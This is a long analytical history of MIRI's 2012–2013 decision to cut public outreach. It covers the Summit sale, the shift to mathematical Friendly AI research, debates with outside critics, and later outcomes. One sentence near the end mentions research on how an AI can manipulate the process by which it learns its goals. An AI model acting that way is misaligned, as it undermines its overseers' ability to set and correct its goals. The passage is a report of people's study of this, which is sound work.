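# MIRI's "2013 in Review: Outreach" and its decision to scale outreach down

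## Why MIRI decided to cut outreach, 2012–2013

*2013 in Review: Outreach* is a blog post that Luke Muehlhauser published in January 2014 as executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the danger from AI systems more intelligent than people. The post reviews a year in which MIRI did far less than before to publicize that danger, having sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, at the end of 2012. Muehlhauser wrote little in it about why MIRI had made the cut. The reasons appear in the newsletters and fundraising appeal from the winter of the sale, a strategy post from April 2013, and the transcript of a long argument that October with three outside critics.

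### The institute before 2013

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded MIRI in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. ("The singularity" is a loose term for the point at which machines overtake human intelligence.) It declared on its tax forms that its purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Over the next three years Yudkowsky came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, which meant that making it friendly would be the hard part.

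Yudkowsky first took the argument straight to people interested in future technology. Muehlhauser later said that this went badly because they had come for the technology, were not especially good at reasoning, and gave replies to basic arguments that resembled free association. So Yudkowsky began to write for people who wanted to think better. In April 2009 he finished the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning that became the core of Less Wrong, the discussion forum he had started two months earlier. In February 2010 he began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMoR), an online novel whose hero applies the scientific method to magic. Less Wrong also became a source of recruits, and many visiting fellows first heard of the institute there. Some Less Wrong readers also took up effective altruism, a young movement of people trying to work out which uses of money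 and time do the most good.

The Summit was a more conventional sort of outreach. The institute founded it in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, and MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page describes about 25 speakers over two days and audiences of more than 800. AI was only one of its subjects, and the 2012 programme included talks on personal genomics, viruses and the history of violence. But it reached people who mattered to the field. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of the AI company DeepMind, spoke in 2010. The Summit made little money. *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), an announcement from the institute's side, described the earlier Summits as media successes but not fundraising successes. In February 2011, when the whole institute was spending around $500,000 a year, the staff told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that the event was "(slightly)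 revenue-positive".

Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and became executive director that November. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he recalled that one of his first projects was writing the institute's first strategic plan, on which he and his colleagues spent more than a hundred hours. Its four priorities for 2011–2012 were, in order, research for a public audience; outreach, education and fundraising; better management; and the Summit. The institute also ran training in practical reasoning, which it spun off in 2012 as a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR).

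### The sale of the Summit

Singularity University, a Silicon Valley teaching organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded, approached the institute about buying the Summit in late 2011. In mid-2012 the institute agreed to negotiate and provisionally decided to reduce its outreach. The decision depended on the deal; Muehlhauser wrote in the 2014 review that MIRI would have kept running the Summit if Singularity University had not acquired it.

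The parties announced the sale on 6 December 2012 (Singularity University, 2012). Singularity University took over the conference, the Singularity Institute brand and the domain singularity.org. The institute stayed on as co-producer of the conference for some later years, but it needed a new name and became MIRI at the end of January 2013. The press release does not include a price. Muehlhauser wrote only of "a sizable chunk of funding" in MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter*. Most of it went into a special fund for Friendly AI researchers and could not be used for daily operations.

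The condition suggests that MIRI's leaders thought the Summit was worth running, but worth less than the buyer's money plus the staff time a sale would free. If they had thought it a waste of effort, they could have closed it without a buyer. The reasons MIRI published in 2013 therefore explain a decision that an outside offer had already partly determined.

In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser wrote that the institute had spent twelve years largely building a movement, to gain supporters and a pool of possible researchers, and could now declare "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He said qualified people were available to hire, and the constraint was money to pay them. He was writing to donors during an appeal for $115,000, so one would expect him to present the past as an achievement and the future as underfunded. Still, his argument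 was that outreach had produced enough supporters and possible researchers, not that it didn't work.

Criticism may also have contributed to the decision. GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky had written that the risks from AI deserved serious discussion but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors, and in May 2012 he explained his reasoning at length on Less Wrong. Muehlhauser did not list the critique among the reasons for the pivot, and it is hard to tell how much it mattered.

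The change was large for a small organisation. The media director, Michael Anissimov, left in January 2013, and MIRI's March newsletter attributed his departure to the sale and to "major changes" in its communications strategy. Total expenses fell from about $1.31 million in 2012 to $0.70 million in 2013, while revenue rose slightly, according to the tax data in Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research*. The fall in expenses reflects both the end of the Summit and the departure of CFAR, so it does not show how much MIRI had spent on outreach alone.

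### The strategy of April 2013

Between January and March 2013, MIRI's staff spent dozens of hours on planning and consulted more than 20 outside advisers. The resulting post, *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, confirmed the cut to outreach and added a second decision, to concentrate research on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

MIRI gave two reasons for doing less outreach. First, it was "not clear" that additional outreach had high marginal value. Second, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford had recently increased its outreach on AI, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge was starting to do the same. Both had prestige that MIRI could not match, and MIRI pointed to the press coverage CSER had received in November 2012.

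MIRI gave little evidence for either reason. The first is an admission of ignorance, and MIRI offered no figures on how many donors or researchers the Summit had brought in, or how many minds it had changed. The second is a better argument, but it is about who should do the outreach, and it holds only as long as FHI and CSER keep doing it well enough that MIRI's absence makes no difference.

MIRI's case for mathematics was separate and rather more developed. MIRI used "Friendly AI research" to mean work towards an AI that could improve itself while reliably keeping humane values. Some of the open questions were philosophical, such as how to extrapolate what humans value, and MIRI thought they were still too confused to state precisely. Others could already be stated as mathematics. MIRI hoped to turn the philosophical questions into mathematical ones over time, much as Claude Shannon had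 done with the concept of information.

One example was what MIRI called the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an AI will rewrite itself only if it can prove that the new version will act safely. The new version also acts on proofs, so the old one must first prove that whatever the new version proves is true. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove this in general, even about itself. The problem was to describe an agent that could still approve a successor as capable as itself.

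MIRI chose mathematical research over writing more of its explanatory and strategic papers. It said the explanatory papers had been very useful because thousands of visitors to its website read them, but it doubted that more would add much when a survey article and a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom were on the way. It applied the same marginal reasoning to outreach. Good strategic research was still valuable but hard to get, since few people knew enough to do it. MIRI thought it had a comparative advantage in mathematics because Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical side of the subject.

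It was also easier to interest academics in mathematics. Strategic work on AI risk required researchers to accept several contested assumptions before they took an interest, while a mathematician could enjoy a well-posed problem without believing any of them. When MIRI posted a draft result on its blog, the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers and several other professional mathematicians read it and commented within hours. The post doesn't address whether people drawn in by the logic would come to worry about AI.

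The work was cheap, too. At MIRI's first workshop, in November 2012, four people spent a week on one problem and produced what they estimated was the equivalent of one to three papers. They developed a logic that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, which partly avoids the limit set by Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently rich formal language cannot define its own truth. MIRI planned further workshops of four to eight people at about $5,000 each. The *August 2012 Newsletter* (Muehlhauser, 2012) advertised two-day tickets to that year's Summit at $635, so a workshop would cost about as much as eight tickets. MIRI preferred workshops to hiring because it could test different groups and formats before committing to salaries. By July 2013, *Greetings from the Executive Director* (Muehlhauser, 2013) reported six new research papers for the year.

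### The argument with Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei

On 27 October 2013 Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky met Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who all took AI risk seriously but doubted MIRI's approach to it. Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Amodei was a postdoctoral biophysicist there who later became chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Much of the 62-page edited transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, is about whether anyone could inspect or test a powerful AI well enough to trust it.

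Muehlhauser gave several reasons for moving from strategic to technical research at the beginning of 2013. He thought that someone had to start making technical progress and that nobody else would. He expected some strategic insights to come only from trying to design the systems. He also said that technical problems attracted exceptionally able people, whom he could then get thinking about strategy, and he was recruiting workshop participants into a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's book. He found academics more receptive to technical work. Finally, other groups now did much of what MIRI used to do, with CFAR running rationality training, FHI working on strategy, and the Centre for Effective Altruism building a community.

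MIRI wanted safety built into an AI from the ground up. Steinhardt objected that this was one end of a sliding scale, on which the more technical work one does on safety, the later in an AI's development one can add it. Building it in from the start, he argued, needs the least technical work, "but at the cost of much more outreach", because the developers have to be persuaded before they begin. If he was right, MIRI chose the approach that most needs outreach in the same year that it scaled its outreach down.

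MIRI had a partial answer to Steinhardt's objection, though the conversation turned to technical questions before anyone put it to him directly. Yudkowsky did not expect to hand safety results to "a random AGI project" 30 years later (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human abilities). He thought only a project that had cared about safety from the start could use them, and he was gathering people to do the research rather than to influence others. Under this plan, MIRI would rely on a few committed researchers instead of persuading the industry. That answers Steinhardt's objection only if those researchers, or a project that shares their concern, build AGI first.

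Karnofsky thought it was hopeless for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained himself to tackle a problem this big. He thought it had to become a field "like string theory", with many brilliant academics working on it independently. Muehlhauser called the worry about a small nonprofit "quite reasonable". Yudkowsky replied that he would be keener on a whole field if he could imagine everyone knowing how to build a Friendly AI without anybody having learned to build an unfriendly one five years earlier. Karnofsky answered that people had agreed to hold back dangerous technologies before, often with governments taking control.

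They also disagreed about whom to approach. Karnofsky wanted MIRI to spend more time with Steinhardt's colleagues, who worked on AI, and less on "whatever academics we can get to pay attention to us". Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. Karnofsky thought academics mainly lacked the habit of choosing problems by their importance, and that they would work well on this one once they were drawn to it for any reason. Yudkowsky thought they lacked several other things too. He said newcomers to Friendly AI kept proposing schemes without asking how those schemes would fail.

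Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky both disputed that they were ignoring academia. Muehlhauser said he saw engaging with it as a large part of his daily work, and Yudkowsky had just lectured at MIT. Muehlhauser said the real dispute was partly about which researchers to talk to and partly about secrecy, since knowing how to build a safe AI might also help someone build an unsafe one.

MIRI had chosen its showpiece problem, the Löbian obstacle, with an audience in mind. Yudkowsky did not think it was an important barrier to building AI, and it might never arise in a real system. He valued it because it was defined clearly enough for other people to work on. Steinhardt had heard him say this several times and still thought the obstacle had to be overcome. Amodei thought MIRI was making the job too hard, and that if it explained in plain English what the problem was and why it mattered, academics would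 formalise it themselves. Yudkowsky did not want to rely on that. According to MIRI's summary of the disagreements, he thought the institute had to get a problem half or even four-fifths solved before anyone outside would take it up. The research programme was therefore partly outreach, aimed at a few hundred mathematicians rather than at the general public, as the Summit had been.

The participants discussed the wider public only briefly, when they talked about politicians. Karnofsky thought it was fairly easy to win powerful people's support once you could say that a technology affected national security. Yudkowsky ranked dangers from easiest to hardest for outsiders to understand, in the order asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and AI. He thought a government could understand the dangers up to engineered viruses, but not the last two. Amodei replied that the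 US defence research agency DARPA had at one time declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety fears, so officials could be more alert than Yudkowsky thought.

Yudkowsky then said he had based much of his strategy on the experience of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group that had tried to engage academics and, in his view, failed. This was a single case, and the two sides disagreed about what it showed. Amodei had looked at Foresight's ideas on reversible computing, which was meant to limit the heat from very small, fast computers, and found them unconvincing. If he was right, academics may have had good reason not to engage with Foresight. Karnofsky moved everyone to a room with a whiteboard before they could settle the question.

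## What the January 2014 review reported and concluded

Muehlhauser published the outreach review on 20 January 2014, nine months after MIRI's strategy post. It mainly compares direct and indirect outreach. He did not revisit the case for technical research, which he had made in the strategy post, and he left outreach to particular researchers for later parts of the 2013 review. He concluded that some kinds of indirect outreach had proved "pretty cost-effective" for MIRI's goals, and that MIRI should do more of them in 2014 while cutting direct outreach further.

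### Two kinds of outreach

MIRI used "direct outreach" to mean telling people about its own mission, which it then called the superintelligence control problem, or how to keep control of an AI far more capable than people. "Indirect outreach" meant spreading other ideas that make the mission easier to understand later, without discussing the mission itself. Muehlhauser's examples were effective altruism, applied rationality, global catastrophic risks and the "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways a system could fail.

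The distinction depends on inferential distance, the number of unfamiliar steps between what an audience already believes and a new claim. To follow MIRI's argument, a listener had to accept that machines could become more intelligent than people, and that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis). MIRI also argued that machines with very different goals would pursue some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival, which it called convergent instrumental values. Someone who hears all this for the first time in one conversation may dismiss the conclusion as absurd without finding a fault in the argument. People who already worry about rare catastrophes have fewer unfamiliar steps to accept.

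### Direct outreach in 2013

Without a Summit, MIRI did little direct outreach in 2013. The table gives the main efforts, with Muehlhauser's figures and his judgement of each.

| Effort | Figures | Muehlhauser's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| New website, intelligence.org | 28,613 visitors a month, against 14,843 on the old domain | Clearly worthwhile |
| Social media | About 5,000 Facebook likes, a count he thought artificially high | Worthwhile for keeping existing supporters engaged |
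| General-audience talks | Effective Altruism Summit, about 50 people; Stanford and Quixey, 40 each; Oxford, 30; Facebook, 20; Heroku, 15 | Worthwhile at the Effective Altruism Summit; no specific evidence of value elsewhere, beyond contact with existing supporters |
| Two events in the San Francisco Bay Area | About 65 and 75 guests | Valuable for staying in touch with supporters |
| Two ebooks of older material | 1,379 purchases of one, at least 1,240 downloads of the other | Probably worth the small expense |
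| Two reviews of James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* | At least 80 purchases of the book | Too recent to judge |
| Conversations at networking events | None given | Negligible value |

Muehlhauser's estimates of the talk audiences, made from memory, add up to 195 people, less than a quarter of the audience at a single Summit. Most guests at the two events, a relaunch under MIRI's new name and a launch for Barrat's book, were close friends of the institute. MIRI had invited several major journalists to each event but got no major press stories. Its newsletter grew about 9.5%, from 9,152 subscribers in January to 10,024 in late December. Muehlhauser's review of Barrat's book, a popular account of the dangers of AI that describes MIRI's work, had about 8,500 page views in its first month and led to at least 20 purchases.

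Web traffic was the exception, almost doubling in the year that MIRI cut its outreach. But many of the visitors probably came for the research. In the next part of the review, MIRI reported about 15,500 page views for an article on when AI would arrive, and about 13,500 each for interviews with the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Hadi Esmaeilzadeh. MIRI counted all three as research, though Muehlhauser acknowledged that the Aaronson interview was also general outreach. MIRI's public work had therefore not shrunk quite as much as its outreach list implies.

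Only the talks at the Effective Altruism Summit had results that MIRI could trace. Some donations followed, which Muehlhauser attributed to the shorter inferential distance. That is plausible, but many people at such a meeting are also looking for somewhere to give money. An engineer at Heroku, a software company, could have found the argument just as convincing without doing anything MIRI would hear about.

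Muehlhauser took the lack of visible results from the other talks as "non-negligible evidence of absence" of useful effects, though he admitted that he had not strongly expected to see results so soon. The strength of this evidence depends on how often a successful talk produces visible results within the year. If the chance were one in five, one talk without visible results would lower the odds that it worked by a fifth. Five such talks would lower the odds that this kind of talk works by about two-thirds, if each had an independent chance of producing visible results. "Non-negligible" therefore seems fair, but the one-in-five figure is invented, and Muehlhauser had no estimate of his own.

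### Indirect outreach and the audience filter

MIRI's largest indirect effort was HPMoR. Yudkowsky wrote new chapters in 2013, and MIRI gave more than 2,500 paperback copies of the first 17 chapters to schools, universities and companies. The novel was his private project, but MIRI kept paying his salary while he took time off from his other work to write it. MIRI also produced several front-page posts for Less Wrong on topics such as decision theory and rough numerical estimation, but Muehlhauser found their effects hard to measure. The MIRI researcher Carl Shulman contributed research and careers advice to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). According to MIRI, this had "measurable effects" on the money and attention going to long-term philanthropy, but Muehlhauser gave no measurements.

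When he saw someone do something useful for MIRI for the first time, such as donating or doing research, he usually asked how they had become involved. He traced the story back to their first contact with MIRI, its close friends, or something either had produced. HPMoR had become the most common answer, followed by the Sequences.

The other evidence came from web statistics. The paperback stops partway through chapter 17, so readers who continue online would probably start there. Chapter 17 had significantly more visits than any other chapter except the first ten and newly released ones, and Muehlhauser guessed that the paperbacks sent 100 to 400 people a month to the novel's website. The reasoning is clever, but the top of the range looks high. At 400 a month, 2,500 copies would each have sent one reader to the site in a little over six months, so the rate could continue only if MIRI kept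 printing copies or readers passed theirs on. The web statistics also give no evidence that the people who kept reading the novel had any connection with AI.

Muehlhauser thought all this fitted MIRI's earlier history. Yudkowsky's early appeals to people interested in future technology had gone badly, while the Sequences and HPMoR attracted people who wanted to reason better. Muehlhauser called this the "primary audience filter", and said such people were more likely to do something useful when MIRI later made the case to them for effective altruism or Friendly AI research. According to MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), the people who had contributed most to Friendly AI research had read the Sequences and been influenced by them. This fits the argument, but MIRI had recruited heavily from the forum where the Sequences appeared, so many of its contributors would probably have read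 them anyway.

The indirect work might have helped because the writing taught people ideas they need to understand AI risk, or because it attracted people who would have understood it anyway. Muehlhauser's account includes both. MIRI needs more of this writing if it mainly teaches. If it mainly attracts the right people, MIRI could also look for them elsewhere and tell them about AI directly.

The Effective Altruism Summit complicates the comparison between direct and indirect outreach, because the talks there were direct outreach. According to Muehlhauser, they worked because the audience already knew some of the ideas that MIRI's indirect outreach was meant to spread. Readers of HPMoR also became useful to MIRI only after somebody told them about its mission. The two kinds of outreach look more like stages of one process than competing uses of the same budget, and counting first contacts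 gives all the credit to the earlier stage.

### Whether the evidence supported the conclusion

Muehlhauser claimed cost-effectiveness without comparing any costs, the largest of which was probably Yudkowsky's time. At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time staff and counted only Yudkowsky as a researcher. It had made technical research its priority, and it was trying to reduce the time researchers spent on explanatory writing after the paper on the Löbian obstacle took about two months of it. Yet it was paying its only full-time researcher to write fiction. That may have been a good use of his time, but a talk to 40 people at Stanford takes far less, and comparing only their effects can't show which was more cost-effective.

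MIRI could probably have made at least a rough comparison. In 2013 it adopted time-tracking software that, it reported, made it easy to estimate how much staff time each major project took. Three weeks after the outreach review, Muehlhauser made such a comparison for research. An expert interview took a few hours of staff time and an in-depth analysis took 10 to 60 hours, so he planned more interviews. He gave no such figures for the talks, the paperbacks or the chapters of HPMoR.

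Muehlhauser gathered the evidence on first contacts in conversation, and did not say how many people he asked or what share of them named HPMoR. He asked only people who had already helped, which leaves out everyone who read the novel and did nothing, and everyone it put off. A work with a very large readership can produce more donors than a talk even if it persuades a far smaller share of its audience. That would still be a good reason to write it if it took few resources, but it would not show that the indirect approach works better on any given person.

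The two kinds of outreach had also not had equal time to work. HPMoR had been online since February 2010, and a donor who appeared in 2013 might have read it years before. The ebooks, the reviews and several of the talks were months or weeks old. Even if the existing novel had been a great success, that would be weak evidence of how many more supporters MIRI could expect from another chapter.

The Summit is the better comparison, and it supports Muehlhauser. It had been running since 2006, three years longer than HPMoR and the finished Sequences, and was by far MIRI's largest direct effort. Yet if HPMoR and the Sequences were the two most common first contacts, the Summit came third at best. The count was informal, and the Summit reached far fewer people than the internet. Still, this is probably the best evidence in the review that MIRI did not give up its main source of supporters when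 it sold the Summit.

These results concern donations and research, which MIRI wanted at the time. Muehlhauser's count would not have included a voter who became worried about AI, or an official who remembered a talk when the subject came up at work. The review is therefore little evidence about whether direct outreach can change public opinion or government policy, which MIRI had hardly tried to do in 2013.

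Muehlhauser called the review personal and qualitative, and said he was usually speaking for himself rather than for the institute. In the first part, on operations, he wrote that MIRI had not found good measures of what it cared about. He gave what he called "poor reasons" for this: executives had spent too much of the year on administrative improvements, and he had set no deadlines for developing the measures because other work felt more urgent.

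He also wrote in a footnote to the outreach review that MIRI was gathering much more information on the effects of both kinds of outreach, which would take several months. He said the new data might overturn his conclusions but would more likely "slightly adjust them". In February he still had no quantitative measures for the research programme, and suggested surveying the people MIRI hoped to influence.

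MIRI does not seem to have published the outreach data. The June 2014 strategic plan does not include them, though it continued the cut in public outreach, partly on the grounds that university groups were succeeding at the same work. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) calls HPMoR "a surprisingly effective outreach tool" but gives no figures either. In it, Muehlhauser says he kept the review short partly because the five-part review of 2013 had taken more effort than it was worth. The conclusions of January 2014 therefore rest on the evidence he had that month, which justifies more experiments with HPMoR but is not enough to rank the two kinds of outreach by value for money.

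### Steinhardt's alternative

The day after the review appeared, Muehlhauser discussed MIRI's strategy again with Jacob Steinhardt, one of the critics from the October meeting. Steinhardt thought inferential distance might not be MIRI's main difficulty "when it comes to engaging other researchers". In MIRI's edited transcript, he put more weight on cultural distance and poor communication.

Steinhardt would introduce the subject without most of the unfamiliar steps. He would begin with the harm that badly engineered systems already cause, point out that people rely more and more on autonomous systems, and conclude that somebody must work out how to prevent unacceptable software errors. A listener can agree with all of that without believing in superintelligence. Steinhardt himself thought the problem was very important, though he did not accept all of MIRI's views. But one of the first things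 he saw on MIRI's website was the orthogonality thesis, which he disagreed with.

Muehlhauser had already drafted an article along these lines, "Trustworthy autonomous programs". Some people had disliked the approach because they feared it would draw researchers into work of almost no value. He thought it was worth trying, but he had a related worry from MIRI's workshops. Participants who treated a problem as an interesting logic puzzle could work all day on something close to what MIRI wanted and produce nothing useful for Friendly AI. The most productive participants kept asking how an AI would use the result. So even if Steinhardt's introduction brought in more researchers, MIRI would still have to get them to care about its own problem.

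Muehlhauser also defended his diagnosis that AI researchers lacked knowledge of the subject. He said they would tell him that human-level AI was 300 years away, but when he asked, they said they had read nothing on the question. They had never thought about it much, let alone studied the arguments and rejected them, and did not want to spend time on it. Steinhardt described much the same conversations but was more sympathetic to the researchers. He said that long-range predictions have a bad record, and that a researcher can sensibly work on the next important problem whether AI is 20 or 100 years away. He thought they had reasonable doubts about whether the knowledge was worth acquiring.

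Steinhardt was less impressed than Muehlhauser by the audience that Yudkowsky's writing attracted. He said the writing had brought many people to Less Wrong but was better at "evangelizing for a particular view" than at being clear and concise, and that able, sceptical people did not necessarily want to be evangelized. He thought Muehlhauser's plainer style would probably do better with academics. If he was right, Yudkowsky's writing had also put off some researchers, whom Muehlhauser's count of first contacts did not include.

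Muehlhauser partly agreed. In the February part of the review, on Friendly AI research, he wrote that "communication style matters a lot" and referred readers to the conversation with Steinhardt. The most common complaint he heard from the researchers he most wanted was that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to understand without a lot of effort.

Steinhardt was talking about researchers, whom the outreach review had set aside, so he did not contradict its findings about the public. But his point may apply more widely, because inferential distance depends on where the speaker wants the listener to end up. MIRI was trying to bring people all the way to the idea of superintelligence. A speaker who wanted only public support for safer AI might have had much less to explain. Muehlhauser had tried several presentations at the networking events and concluded that the gap was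 "just too great", but he did not describe them, so there is no way to know whether any resembled Steinhardt's.

### The plan for 2014

By January 2014, Muehlhauser was more confident than he had been in April 2013 that certain kinds of indirect outreach were the better choice for MIRI. He expected to keep reducing direct outreach, with at least two probable exceptions. One was *Smarter Than Us*, a short book on AI by Stuart Armstrong that had been finished since late 2012 but was waiting for someone at MIRI to have time to turn it into an ebook. The other was a piece about the forthcoming film *Transcendence*, which he called a "unique opportunity to direct many eyeballs to our writings".

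MIRI would probably also help promote Nick Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence*. Muehlhauser classed this as outreach to researchers because the book was a scholarly monograph, so he did not count it as a third exception.

For indirect outreach, MIRI would give Yudkowsky time to write more of HPMoR, distribute more paperbacks and publish the Sequences as an ebook. It would also advise and otherwise support groups whose outreach helped it indirectly, such as CFAR and CEA.

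## What came of the decision, 2014–2022

When MIRI cut its outreach, it was betting that other people would publicize the danger from AI and that its own technical research would be worth more than outreach. Within two years, other people were publicizing the danger. Whether the research was worth more is harder to judge, partly because MIRI later stopped publishing most of its results.

### Outreach by other people

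In June 2014 MIRI planned to leave most public outreach to FHI, CSER, the new Future of Life Institute (FLI) at MIT, and individuals such as James Barrat and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Muehlhauser was more confident in this division of labour than he had been a year earlier. He wrote that the three institutes had done well with the public, partly because of their university affiliations and impressive advisory boards. MIRI had also heard that AI researchers were beginning to ask what the technical research agenda was, and what they and their students could do. MIRI was already writing an agenda, so if the reports were right, other people's outreach was creating an audience for its research.

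MIRI's own outreach shrank in 2014 to a short book, four talks at effective altruism events, some interviews, a stop on Nick Bostrom's book tour and further chapters of HPMoR. Yet outreach about its core concerns "massively increased" that year, according to MIRI's review of 2014. Muehlhauser gave most of the credit to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who had taken the subject to the media, and to CSER and FLI. He thought this was largely why Edge.org made long-term AI risk the subject of its annual question to prominent thinkers.

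He had no figures for the increase, and some of the attention involved misunderstandings. MIRI's publications that year included "Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on 'The Myth of AI'" and "Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence". Still, the subject had become much better known with almost no money or effort from MIRI. This is good evidence for the division of labour, but it is not good evidence that MIRI's withdrawal helped. Bostrom was already writing his book when MIRI cut its outreach, and there is no reason to think Hawking or Musk would have kept quiet if MIRI had still been running the Summit.

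The same events fit less well with Muehlhauser's conclusion about direct outreach. At networking events he had found the inferential distance "just too great". Within the year Hawking and Musk were warning a mass audience about AI without first teaching it applied rationality. People will apparently listen to a famous physicist on a subject they would dismiss from a stranger at a party. Bostrom's book also reached both of the audiences that MIRI had treated separately. Muehlhauser had classed it as outreach to researchers, but in his review of 2014, written the following year, he said it had both helped explain the field to them and been a main cause of the public attention.

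MIRI later offered another explanation for why the idea spread. Nate Soares (2018), who had joined MIRI as a researcher in 2014 and later became its executive director, argued in *2018 Update* that machine-learning scientists began to take AI risk seriously only after its main proponents had cleared up their own confusions. In 1998, he wrote, even people who are now serious thinkers on the subject said confused things about it, and evangelism would have done little good because good scientists can recognize nonsense. By 2018, he wrote, a 14-year-old could avoid those confusions by reading *Superintelligence*. If Soares was right, research has to come before outreach. Bostrom had both a clear argument and a post at Oxford, so his success doesn't show whether clarity or standing matters more. But Hawking and Musk brought standing without adding much clarity, so standing probably explains a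 good deal of the idea's spread among the general public.

FLI also funded 37 research projects from nearly 300 applicants, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, in subjects that included law and economics as well as computer science. One grant went to Benja Fallenstein at MIRI. Applicants don't necessarily share a funder's worries, but these applicants were a far wider group than MIRI had reached by itself. Of the 35 researchers who came to MIRI's workshops in 2013, three held faculty positions.

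### The later effects of MIRI's own outreach

Muehlhauser could not have known in January 2014 what a teenager then reading HPMoR would be doing six years later. In late 2020 Open Philanthropy, the grantmaking organisation that Holden Karnofsky went on to lead, collected some evidence by surveying 217 people. Most of them were involved or interested in "longtermist" work, which aims to improve the far future and includes much of the work on AI risk. Eli Rose, who ran the survey, asked them what had most increased the good they expected to do, and compared 34 organisations, bodies of writing and meeting places on several measures.

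The group that did well on most of the measures included FHI, CEA, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, local and university effective altruism groups, and the writing of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the philosopher Peter Singer. Less Wrong and CFAR were in a second group, which did as well on some measures and worse on others. MIRI itself was in neither group. Open Philanthropy also found that these people were somewhat more likely to have first met the ideas through Less Wrong or HPMoR than respondents to a broader survey of effective altruists that year.

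This is better evidence for Muehlhauser's view of HPMoR and the Sequences than he had. It doesn't show that indirect outreach beats direct outreach, because Bostrom, who wrote about superintelligence directly, did about as well as Yudkowsky. Like Muehlhauser, Rose learned little about readers whom the writing had put off, because he had invited people whose careers already looked promising. Even among the people he asked, influences connected with the rationality movement around Less Wrong drew negative reactions more often than others. That fits Jacob Steinhardt's suspicion that Yudkowsky's style did not suit everyone.

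Half of the people whose first encounter with these ideas could be dated had it in 2015 or later, and Yudkowsky finished HPMoR in March 2015. Much of the effect may therefore have come from writing that was already complete and cost MIRI almost nothing to keep available. The effect weakened over time, at least for Less Wrong, which had become less important as a route into effective altruism by the time of *EA Survey 2022*.

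The Summit had a different kind of effect through DeepMind. According to Millicosm's *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg took Hassabis to the Summit when the two were looking for their first funding. Legg introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel. Mallaby had spent more than thirty hours talking to Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. Keach Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, also credits Yudkowsky with helping to connect DeepMind with Thiel and with inspiring one of the company's founders.

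Thiel invested about $2.25 million, Business Insider reported, citing The New York Times. Hassabis knew Thiel loved chess and had prepared for a year to meet him. He approached him at a party at Thiel's home with a remark about bishops and knights. There is good evidence that Yudkowsky made the introduction, but someone as determined as Hassabis might have reached Thiel and secured funding for DeepMind without it.

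It is also unclear whether MIRI should count this as a success. Its conference had helped to finance a company that set out to build the technology MIRI feared. But DeepMind later did its own safety research, and in 2020 Legg and two colleagues there worked with Stuart Armstrong, a MIRI research associate, on how an AI can manipulate the process by which it learns its goals. Muehlhauser's informal count of how donors and researchers first encountered MIRI would not have included this episode, though one introduction at the Summit probably mattered more than any of the talks he reviewed.

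### The mathematical research

MIRI's published research grew quickly at first. In MIRI's review of its Friendly AI research, Muehlhauser wrote that it seemed to him MIRI had made about as much public progress in 2013 as in all its earlier years together. The earlier total was small: a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three somewhat technical papers. He added that, counting his unpublished work, Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress before 2013 than MIRI and its workshops made that year. Some of the growth therefore came from MIRI writing up problems that Yudkowsky had been thinking about for years.

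MIRI released 10 technical papers and reports in 2013 and 14 in 2014. Seven of the 2013 publications were unusually short and followed a single workshop in December. The number of full-time researchers rose from one at the end of 2013 to four by the spring of 2015. MIRI found the first two recruits, Fallenstein and Soares, through its workshops. Soares had prepared for his workshop by working through textbooks from a reading list on MIRI's website. Outside MIRI, however, the workshops led to less independent work than Muehlhauser had hoped.

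In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried to assess the quality of MIRI's research, which none of the evidence above shows. All three of MIRI's critics from the October 2013 meeting took part. Karnofsky helped make the decision, and Steinhardt and Dario Amodei were two of the four main technical advisers. The advisers and eight outside academics examined five results from 2015 and 2016 that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. The results belonged to Agent Foundations, the research agenda that grew out of the 2013 papers, but did not include those papers.

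The reviewers found the work as a whole "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total to what an intelligent graduate student might do without supervision in one to three years. The clearest exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on getting a proof-checking system to reason about systems like itself. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work. It was also the paper closest to the Löbian obstacle, MIRI's showpiece problem of 2013.

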